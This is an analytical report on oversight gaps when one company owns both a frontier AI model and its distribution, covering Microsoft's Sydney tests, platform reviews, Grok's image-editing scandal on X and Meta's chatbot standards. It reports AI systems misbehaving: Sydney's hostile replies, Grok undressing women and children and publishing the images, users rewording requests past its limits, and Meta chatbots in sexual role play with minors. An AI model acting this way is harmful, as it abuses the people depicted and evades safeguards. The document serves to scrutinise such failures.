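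Microsoft might have expected this from its trials in India. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and had answered a threat to report it by saying that nobody would listen. Semafor found another tester on the forum who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and a support agent who did not seem to know which product the testers meant. Mollman could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were genuine, although they closely resemble what other users saw in February.

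It is also unclear which model Gupta was using. Microsoft said in 2023 that Sydney was a feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Either way, the complaints were public more than two months before the launch. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said after the launch that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab." Even if he was right, users had already discovered it outside the lab, and apparently nobody who could have delayed the launch was reading the forum where they had reported it.

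Microsoft acted quickly once the behaviour made the news. Before the end of February it had limited the length of conversations, because it had concluded that very long ones could confuse the model. The harm was modest. Several people had unpleasant conversations, and Microsoft was embarrassed. How the decision came about matters more than its consequences, because the same two companies would have followed the same procedure for a model with worse faults.

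OpenAI saw the danger in advance in the Bing case and, by the *New Yorker*'s account, objected in the Indian one, but it had no way to make Microsoft listen. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own cloud, so OpenAI could hardly switch them off, and quarrelling publicly would have meant opposing the company that supplied its computers. Microsoft also had reason to discount the warning about Bing, because a slower Bing would have meant less competition for ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

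Microsoft also had financial reasons to favour release. TheWrap put its stake in OpenAI at 49%, above the 40% at which the platform in the earlier hypothetical stopped refusing a risky release. Microsoft also stood to gain directly because it owned Bing and hoped to take search users from Google.

Separate ownership helped the public eventually learn of the Indian test. People at OpenAI knew about it and had little reason to protect Microsoft, and the news came out largely through insiders' accounts. Had Microsoft owned OpenAI, fewer people outside the responsible chain of command would have known. Disclosure years later cannot protect the people in the test, but it can make the consequences of the next breach more serious. In this case the consequences fell mainly on Altman. His silence about India was among the grievances that led the directors to dismiss him in November 2023, but he was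 back within days.

It is unclear whether the joint board still meets. Both companies now describe their release decisions as mainly internal. OpenAI's 2025 update describes an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to management, and a committee of OpenAI's directors that oversees major releases. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes its in-house reviews and the outside firms and government institutes that help with testing. The joint board could still be operating without publicity.

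Microsoft staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases to the company's in-house review system between July 2025 and June 2026, up from just over 1,300 in all of 2024. Employees answer a few factual questions, and the system automatically directs them to the requirements that fit their product. More than 450 higher-stakes cases, such as systems that affect access to healthcare, received a closer review. The figures count submissions, so they don't measure how often reviewers rejected a case.

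### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Most platform reviews check whether a model will produce content such as hate speech, sexual images or encouragement to self-harm, which filters catch reasonably well. They rarely assess how much the model would help someone trying to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Such a person may get that help through a series of requests that each look harmless.

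Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets rules for five dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with serious cyberattacks; the ability to do expert-level work autonomously, including AI research; the ability to undermine human control; and large-scale manipulation. Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks, looks more closely at any that show frontier capabilities, and rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. If it cannot reduce a risk to medium or low, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

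But these rules cover only Microsoft's own models and other companies' models that Microsoft fine-tunes using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. As worded, the rules would not require Microsoft to run the tests on a rival's model that it only hosts, however capable the model was.

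Reviews of finished products can also miss dangers in the underlying model. Before releasing Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers, Microsoft tested it for four main problems: users who trick it into ignoring its rules, hostile instructions hidden in material it reads, harmful output and inaccuracy. Microsoft then required the agent to get the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. The developer of an underlying model could not easily have supplied this useful safeguard, because it depends on how the product works. But the safeguard does not address whether the model contains dangerous information about pathogens.

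A platform could defend this division of labour. Tests for weapons risks need rare specialists and sometimes secret information, so it is more efficient for the developer to run them once than for every platform to repeat them. Repeating them would also reveal little if all the platforms used the same benchmarks. This argument holds if the developer's tests are good and the developer acts on bad results, but a platform that relies on those tests will not notice if either assumption is false.

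The case for a second opinion is also strongest for help with building weapons, which could do far more harm than most of what content filters catch. Platforms do most of their checking where a mistake would do the least harm. The Deployment Safety Board was an exception, at least formally, because its reviews included identifying a model's capabilities before release.

A platform that tried to fill this gap alone would lose customers, because cloud companies compete to offer new models on the day of release. If one cloud insisted on several weeks of testing for weapons risks, customers could go to a rival that didn't. The testing would mostly protect people with no connection to the platform or the developer, and the developer could still sell the model through many other channels.

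## Companies that own both a frontier model and its distribution in 2026

By the end of 2026, billions of people encountered frontier AI through a search engine, messaging app or operating system run by the company that trained the model. Unlike a cloud marketplace, these products had no separate owner who could refuse to carry the model.

The table lists eight companies that own both a frontier model and its distribution. Their user numbers are not comparable because some count people who used an AI feature, others count everyone who uses the service around it, and some are at least a year old.

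| Company | Models | Own channels | Reach | Can people turn it off? | Who outside can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Search, Android, Chrome, YouTube, Workspace, Gemini app | AI Overviews: over 2.5 billion a month (May 2026). Gemini app: over 1 billion a month (October 2026) | Not fully in Search | Apple, for iPhone apps |
| Meta | Muse | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger | 3.64 billion people a day across all four (third quarter of 2026) | Not Meta AI in WhatsApp; the Muse agent, yes | Apple and Google, for phone apps |
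| SpaceX | Grok | X, Grok app | X: over 600 million (March 2025) | Only its training on their posts | Apple and Google, for phone apps; Microsoft, on its cloud |
| Microsoft | MAI, plus licensed models | Windows, Office, GitHub, Azure | Copilot assistants: 150 million a month (October 2025) | Mostly | Apple and Google, for phone apps; the licensed models' developers |
| Amazon | Nova, plus licensed models | Alexa, Amazon's cloud | 600 million Alexa devices (February 2025) | Early users could go back to the old Alexa | Apple and Google, for the phone app only |
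| OpenAI | GPT | ChatGPT website and apps | Half of US chatbot prompts (June 2026) | They need not open it | Apple and Google, for phone apps |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Doubao app, Douyin | Over 100 million a day (December 2025) | They need not open the app | Chinese regulator; Apple and phone makers' app stores |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen app, Taobao, Alibaba's cloud | 100 million a month (January 2026) | They need not open the app | The same as for ByteDance |

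### Google

Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) lists five Google products with more than three billion users each: Gmail, Search, Android, Chrome and YouTube. Google has been putting Gemini into all of them. In *I/O 2026* (2026), Google's chief executive, Pichai, reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, and more than a billion for AI Mode, a chatbot inside Search. He also announced voice dictation to Gemini in Docs and an agent called Spark that would work inside Chrome. The separate Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in the year to October 2026 (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

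A company that owns both a frontier model and its distribution can release a new model to its users at once. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and made it the default in AI Mode worldwide the same day, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). By contrast, Grok 4 took about twelve weeks to go on general sale in Microsoft's marketplace. Google could move quickly because no other platform had to agree. Its staff had already been using Gemini 3.5 Flash heavily, so the quick release doesn't mean the model was untested.

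Google sometimes limits access to new models despite owning the platforms to distribute them. When it announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, it gave the model first to a group of trusted cyber defenders, and it offered another new model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to paying consumers. Limiting Carbon looks like a safety decision, but limiting Argon is more likely about cost or sales, since Google had just restricted free accounts to its smallest model, Flash-Lite, without giving a reason.

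Users can't completely turn off AI in Google Search. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) describes two partial workarounds. Users can add "-ai" to each query, or choose the Web filter, which shows mostly links and which Chrome users can make their default. Websites have more control because Google began rolling out a way for them to opt out of its AI search features in the summer of 2026, which *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) explains.

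Schools have tried to refuse AI on behalf of their pupils. In August 2026 Google said it had turned on the Gemini chatbot for many children who use Google Classroom, its software for schoolwork. Within weeks the two largest US districts, New York and Los Angeles, announced one-year bans on pupils' use of generative AI, though New York's covers only younger pupils. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that Google then decided to switch the chatbot off by default in schools. But schools that ban AI will still lose Google Search, because, according to a Google vice president, "Search and AI are deeply integrated."

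Keeping AI answers in Google Search looks like a product decision rather than a technical necessity. Google's own Web filter already returns results largely without AI, and an academic quoted in CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026) considers it technically possible to disable the answers. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools do so.

In mid-November the Los Angeles school district removed AI Overviews from the devices it issues to pupils, probably with another company's filtering tool, and Fairfax County in Virginia wrote a browser plug-in for the same purpose. A school district does fairly well on the three tests of an outside check because it can see what appears on its pupils' screens, it controls the devices, and it has to answer to parents. Los Angeles also has half a million pupils, and its chief information officer said it could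 change its default search engine "literally overnight." But a district controls only the devices it owns, so a child who searches on a parent's phone still gets the AI answer.

### Meta

An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Meta's apps in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Meta was late to develop a frontier model. Its apps had billions of users years before it launched Muse Wonder this autumn, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described as its first frontier model.

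WhatsApp carries two AI products. Meta AI is a general chatbot built into the app. *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp* (Medina, 2026) explains that users can delete their chats with it and what they have told it, but can't remove it. Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched in August, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up accounts. *¿Cómo desactivar Muse de WhatsApp?* (Franco, 2026) shows that people can disconnect it from WhatsApp. If Meta was going to let people opt out of only one of these products, Muse was the right choice, because an agent that acts for someone can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers, although the chatbot reaches far more people.

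Meta AI is also becoming more prominent. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) describes a test version that puts conversations with the chatbot in the main chat list, where users can give each one a name and a photo. The update came through Google Play, so Google could in principle have refused the new chat list, but Meta can change the model behind it without an update. Users have had more effect than Google. *Meta pulls the plug on Muse Image following Instagram uproar* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Meta withdrew its Muse Image feature from Instagram in July 2026 after users protested.

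### SpaceX

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, later renamed it X, and founded xAI in 2023. xAI launched Grok on X that November, when the two were still separate companies. xAI bought X in March 2025 in an exchange of shares, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026.

These mergers changed less than they seem to. X could legally have refused Grok in 2023, but Musk controlled both companies, so the decision was his. The same is true of Tesla, which has its own public shareholders but also has Musk as chief executive. It began putting Grok in its new cars in July 2025. Who controls a platform matters more for safety than which company formally owns it. The 2025 merger did change incentives in one way, by giving X's outside investors a share in Grok, so they had less reason to complain if the chatbot drove advertisers away.

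When Musk announced that merger, he said X had more than 600 million active users. Users can keep their posts out of Grok's training data, but doing so does not remove Grok from the service.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft trains its own models, called MAI, but its Copilot assistants in Windows, Office and GitHub have relied mainly on OpenAI's models and, more recently, on other developers' models too. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the Copilots had 150 million monthly users. People can uninstall the Copilot app from Windows and switch the assistant off in Word, and GitHub Copilot users can choose models from several developers.

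*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI models while competing with its customers. Such a company can favour itself through routing bias, steering users' requests towards its own model. Besanson judges that Microsoft voluntarily limited this bias in March 2026, when it moved to offering several developers' models. The move also helps with safety, because Microsoft can easily drop a model that misbehaves when Copilot already runs on several, and this gives it power over its suppliers.

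Microsoft is the second company to review an OpenAI or Anthropic model used in Copilot, but the only one to review its own MAI models. As the MAI models improve, it will be cheaper for Microsoft to send them more requests, and a smaller share of Copilot's answers will come from models that two companies have reviewed. Users will see no visible change.

Amazon also owns both AI models and the platforms that distribute them. Its Nova models and Anthropic's Claude both power Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant, and people talking to a speaker are unlikely to know which model is answering. Amazon said in February 2025 that there were 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. Early users of Alexa+ could return to the older assistant. No outside company reviews what Amazon puts on its own speakers, though Apple and Google review the Alexa phone app. Amazon also sells Nova on its cloud marketplace,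 where it competes with other developers whose models it sells.

Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each work in all four layers of the industry, designing chips, renting out computing, offering models and controlling important applications. But business customers can reject a company's model more easily than consumers can. Besanson notes that many businesses now use software that can send requests from their products to different developers' models. An accountancy firm with such software can abandon a model in an afternoon, while someone who dislikes the AI in a search engine has to stop using the search engine to avoid it.

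### OpenAI

OpenAI has no operating system or large social network. It built its own distribution channel by making ChatGPT popular. Rijo reports that the market research firm Comscore put ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants at 50% in June 2026, down from 70% in January, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore didn't publish the size of its panels or a margin of error, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a shift that large is probably real.

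People can search the web or message a friend without using ChatGPT, so whether they can turn it off is rarely an issue. When another company builds ChatGPT into its own product, that company decides whether users can turn it off.

Apple and Google can remove the ChatGPT app from their stores, but ChatGPT would still be available on the web. Google sells a rival chatbot, so if it removed the app on safety grounds, many people would suspect other motives. In 2025 OpenAI bought a hardware start-up founded by Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone. An OpenAI device would not need another company's app store.

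### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and founded TikTok, trains the Doubao models and runs the Doubao chatbot, which passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen app reached 100 million monthly users in January 2026, about two months after its launch, and Alibaba connected it to its shopping site Taobao so people could buy things by asking for them. Alibaba also publishes the weights of many Qwen models, and platform ownership matters much less for those models.

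The outside parties are different in China, where Google Play does not operate and most Android users get their apps from stores run by phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi. iPhone owners use Apple's store. The government is a stronger gatekeeper than the app stores. Companies must register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before launch, so a single owner can't release a new service without approval. However, the assessment gives a lot of weight to political content, and a model can pass it and still be dangerous in other ways.

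Other apps can also block AI agents from operating them. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone on which ByteDance's AI assistant, Doubao, could tap through apps for the user. Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, resisted, and ByteDance soon removed Doubao's ability to operate it.

### Two contrasts: Anthropic and Apple

Anthropic has a leading model but no mass-market platform. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, estimated that Anthropic took 40% of businesses' spending on access to models in 2025, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate calls for some caution. Much of Anthropic's business goes through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, any of which could refuse a model. Anthropic also sells directly, through its own interface, its Claude app and its coding tool, so if one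 cloud refused a model, Anthropic would lose customers but could still sell it elsewhere.

Anthropic can limit a release without a cloud provider's help. In April 2026 it gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, while it sold the newer Claude Opus 4.7 generally. Besanson treats such tiered access as a possible way to shut out rivals, because companies outside the chosen group can't buy the stronger model. A company that restricts a dangerous model to selected partners is being careful, but it may also be giving them an advantage over their rivals. Google's restriction of Carbon raises the same problem.

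Apple, by contrast, owns a huge platform but buys its model from another company. It had 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026. That month Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those behind a new version of Siri, would be based on Gemini. The models were to run on Apple's devices and in Apple's data centres. Apple therefore decides when a new version reaches its users, can add its own safeguards, and can test the model in the product first. Google can't change Siri overnight, as it can AI Mode. Users can switch off Apple's AI features in the phone's settings, along with the link to ChatGPT that Apple added in 2024.

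A drawback of this arrangement is that Google doesn't run the model for Apple's users, so it has to rely on Apple to report misuse. Apple's independence is also limited. Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, so a falling-out over a bad release could cost Apple a lot of money.

### Shares in each other

Cloud companies have less reason to refuse a model when they have invested in its developer. Ramzanali and Rajan describe companies that are at once one another's competitors, suppliers, customers and investors.

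Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. In the earlier invented example, a risky release earned the developer 5 and cost the platform 2. A platform with Microsoft's terms would get 1 from the revenue share and about 1.1 from its equity stake. Together these slightly exceed its loss of 2, so it would approve the release, but it would refuse if it had only one of them.

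Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents, with no voting rights or board seat. A stake like that gives the platform a reason to approve releases but no way to make the developer more careful. It is arguably worse for safety than a smaller stake with a board seat.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their clouds and own part of Anthropic, so they are not fully independent checks on the model. In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Marciniak makes a similar point about competition, that the variety of models on offer can be less than it appears because several may depend on the same cloud, chip supplier or distribution platform.

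Google owns a stake in SpaceX, which owns Grok, and runs one of the two app stores that could remove Grok from phones. It invested in 2015, long before SpaceX had anything to do with AI. The stake is now big enough to affect the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose results for the third quarter of 2026 included a loss on SpaceX, as מנדזיצקי (2026) reports in *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%*. The stake gives Google a reason to keep Grok in its store, while competing with Grok gives it a reason to remove it, and an outsider couldn't tell from a decision which incentive had driven it.

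Developers also invest in their customers. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, which makes legal software using OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan worry that OpenAI will favour Harvey over other legal start-ups. OpenAI would also lose money if it cut Harvey off for breaking OpenAI's rules.

### Where an outside gatekeeper remains

The iPhone's App Store is the clearest remaining checkpoint. Apple reviews the phone apps of all eight companies in the table. Outside the EU and Japan, where laws require Apple to allow other app stores, most iPhone owners have no easy way to install an app that Apple has refused.

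Android's checkpoint is weaker. Google reviews other companies' apps for Google Play, but its own apps go through a store it owns. Android also lets people install apps from outside the store, and WhatsApp, for example, offers a download on its website. An app that Google rejected would be harder to get but still available.

Neither store reviews a later change to the model on the developer's servers.

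Anyone with a browser can open ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and no company has to approve a new model before it appears on the web. A browser maker could block a model's site, as browsers do with fraudulent sites, but Google owns Chrome, the most widely used browser. No outside company has to approve a model that the owner of a search page, social feed, smart speaker or operating system builds into its own product, either. Apple could remove the Gemini app from iPhones, but their owners would still get Gemini's answers when they searched Google in a browser. The remaining checks are whoever manages the device, such as a school or an employer, and users' willingness to leave.

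## Grok on X and Meta AI: deployments approved by a single owner

On 29 December 2025, X began letting users alter other people's photos with Grok, according to the news site Newswav. Many used the feature to digitally undress women and children, and Grok published the results on X. xAI owned both the chatbot and the network, so no separate company had to agree before the release. Apple, Google, researchers and regulators could only respond afterwards.

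### How the images spread

Anyone could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photo that a stranger had posted, and Grok would post the altered picture in a public reply. A nudify app produces a private file that the user then has to distribute, but on X, making the picture also published it, often where the person in it would see it.

People had already used Grok in 2025 to make fake nudes of Taylor Swift, which worked because its training data included photos of her, according to Ars Technica's *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google’s rules*. The editing function needed only one photo, so people could use it to make fake nudes of anyone.

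Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* for *The New York Times*. The function was two days old when Musk posted, so it is hard to say how much of the increase his posts caused. Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that, at the peak, people were using Grok to undress someone in images thousands of times an hour.

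X benefited from the traffic. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### Counting the images

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about three million.

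The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. Each sampled image represented about 231 images, so CCDH estimated more than 23,000 in total. Because the count was small, another random sample could easily have contained as few as 82 or as many as 122, which would put the estimate between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the reviewers judged every age correctly.

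CCDH's definition of "sexualised" covered sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, and fluids intended to look sexual. The three million therefore include ordinary bikini pictures, and some users may have altered photos of themselves, so the figure is not a count of victims.

Two other counts used different methods. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January, using one AI model to detect women and another to classify images as sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images, of which 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Google's Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. This is higher than CCDH's half a percent,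 but it also counts 18-year-olds and fully dressed children. The three estimates of the sexualised share vary roughly in line with their definitions, and even the lowest implies around 200,000 images of women a day.

For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Making a video takes more effort than editing a photo, but the difference in scale is still very large.

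Researchers could count these images only because Grok posted them publicly. Nobody outside the company knows how many other images people made privately in Grok's app. X has also resisted outside research. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but the appeal was still pending in January 2026.

### Changes to the safeguards

X restricted the function twice within a week, and xAI then changed the Grok app at Apple's insistence.

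| Date (2026) | Change | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January, late in the US (9 January in Europe) | X limited image creation to users who paid for premium features | Pay and carry on |
| 14 January | X blocked requests to Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis | Get pictures of them in leotards or one-piece swimsuits, or make sexual pictures privately in Grok's app and on its website |
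| By 30 January | xAI changed the Grok app until Apple accepted it | Reword requests to get around the limits |

The first restriction cut the number of images considerably, but it also made undressing people a paid feature, as Senator Ron Wyden complained in a statement that The Record quotes.

The company was slower to remove images that Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

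The later limits also failed at times. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok sexualised people even after users said those people had not consented. In April, NBC News documented dozens of new cases from the previous month in which users got Grok to put women in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes, though the volume had fallen a lot since January.

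### Review inside X and xAI

xAI had few people who could have caught the problem before release. For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly consisted of two or three people, writes the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, citing *The Washington Post*. One estimate puts Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year, or at least 28 million for each member of the team. The block on revealing clothing took X about two weeks under pressure, so a larger team could probably have built it before launch.

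X also had a legal duty to look for such risks, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the dangers of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of the three reports X has filed mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed all three variants of Grok, because each is either part of X's service or a related system. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as low risk. To protect minors, the reports relied mainly on checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photo someone else uploads.

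This is one scholar's reading of the law, and X could argue that Grok is a separate product with its own maker. But that argument would let a company offer users two services as one while treating them as separate when it reports to its regulator. If an unrelated company had run Grok, X would have had more reason to include the risk in its report, because it could have blamed that company.

### The app stores

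On 9 January, US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until the company fixed the problem. In the letter, which Wyden's office published, they argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, in public and in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads. They also pointed out that both stores had quickly removed apps for reporting the movements of immigration officers.

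Apple put pressure on xAI but said nothing in public. Its 30 January reply to the senators became public in April, when NBC News obtained it. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its rules and asked for a plan to improve moderation. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough." It then decided that a new version of X had largely solved the problem but that Grok had not, rejected Grok again, and warned that it might remove the app. Apple approved Grok after more changes.

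This is the clearest case so far of an outside company making an integrated developer change a deployment. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) goes further and calls Apple the instigator of the safeguards that xAI announced in January. That probably overstates Apple's role. The account is Apple's own, and press reports of the letter give no dates for the rejections. In the same two weeks, xAI also faced a deadline from a British regulator, a public outcry and blocks on access in two countries.

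Apple's intervention had other weaknesses. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, Apple acted after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage, so it knew little that the public didn't. Rejecting an update leaves installed versions working, so only the threat of removal had real force. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's app still let users generate sexual content in private. If Apple had already approved the app by then, it did so while the app still allowed this.

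Apple also had a reason to be careful with xAI, which had been suing it since August 2025 over claims that the App Store favoured ChatGPT. Removing Grok would have given xAI's lawyers a new example to cite. Apple might have removed a smaller developer's app on the first day.

Google left Grok in its store. Ars Technica noted that Google's rules explicitly banned apps of this kind, but that it rated Grok suitable for teenagers. Google declined to comment, and iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* adds that no reply from Google to the senators has become public. Google may have pressed xAI privately, as Apple did, but there is no evidence that it did. Google's shares in SpaceX are a poor explanation for leaving Grok up, because SpaceX did not take over xAI until February. Google did act on nudify apps. After a report found 20 of them in its store and 18 in Apple's, Google suspended many and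 Apple removed 15, according to Android Authority.

### Regulators

On 19 September 2025, before the scandal, the European Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about Grok's antisemitic posts that summer, according to IT-Online. X still added the image function three months later. In January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, as Brussels Signal (2026) reported, and on 26 January it opened a formal case. The Commission is mainly investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok into its service, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open in early December, more than ten months later.

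The British regulator, Ofcom, started faster. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened an investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 3 February it concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act covers services that let users interact, search the web or obtain pornography, so many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. Ofcom can pursue X over pictures that Grok posts there, but it has much less power over pictures people make in Grok's own app.

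In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had corrected it. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding on the remaining issues. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block the site.

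X faces several other cases in Europe that have nothing to do with the images.

| Case | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, from January 2026 | Grok's functions on X, including the images | Open |
| Ofcom, from January 2026 | Illegal content on X, after the Grok images | Open, with no provisional finding |
| Commission, from December 2023 | How X recommends posts | Extended in January 2026 |
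| Commission's €120 million fine, December 2025 | Blue checkmarks, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data | X is challenging the fine in court |
| X's commitments to Ofcom, May 2026 | Hate and terrorist content | X met its targets for speed, but Ofcom remains concerned |

In July, the Commission accepted the remedies X proposed in the fine case (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). The US government has since backed X's attempt to annul the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Ofcom says that X's May commitments on illegal content are separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, 2026).

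Indonesia and Malaysia moved much faster than either regulator. Both countries blocked Grok around 10 January and restored access a few weeks later. The blocks also cut off people who used the chatbot for ordinary purposes, but they took effect while the images were still spreading.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta policy document of more than 200 pages that the company's staff had reviewed and approved. It set out what behaviour employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots, including Meta AI and the characters on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

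The standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make false claims about public figures if it acknowledged that the claims were untrue. The document said that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal.

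According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, along with its chief ethicist. That is far more review than Grok seems to have had, but all these people worked for Meta, so none of them was an outside check. A platform with a different owner would at least have had the right to ask for the standards, though it might have missed the problem too, since app stores don't normally ask to see a developer's training rules.

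Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version. Two weeks later, it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls.

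The standards describe what Meta permitted, so they don't show how many children had such conversations. But *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported in April 2025 on tests in which Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with accounts registered to minors. Nobody outside the company could compare those tests with the written rules until someone gave Reuters the document.

Reuters reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded product managers for being too cautious about digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. In January 2026, it described internal documents from a lawsuit in which New Mexico alleges that Zuckerberg allowed minors to use the companions despite warnings from safety staff. Meta said the state had picked its evidence selectively.

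### Ownership, staffing and the owner's preferences

Common ownership is one possible explanation for what Grok did, but xAI also had a tiny safety team and an owner who wanted a permissive chatbot. The Grok case alone isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

Common ownership is not enough to cause such a failure. Google and Meta also own both models and platforms, and in Reuters tests their models and ChatGPT refused requests similar to those Grok had accepted. But Reuters ran the tests after the outcry, when every company had reason to be careful, and *Wired* had reported in December that some users got Gemini and ChatGPT to put women in bikinis. Still, neither Google nor OpenAI had a chatbot that posted the results publicly under the victim's photo.

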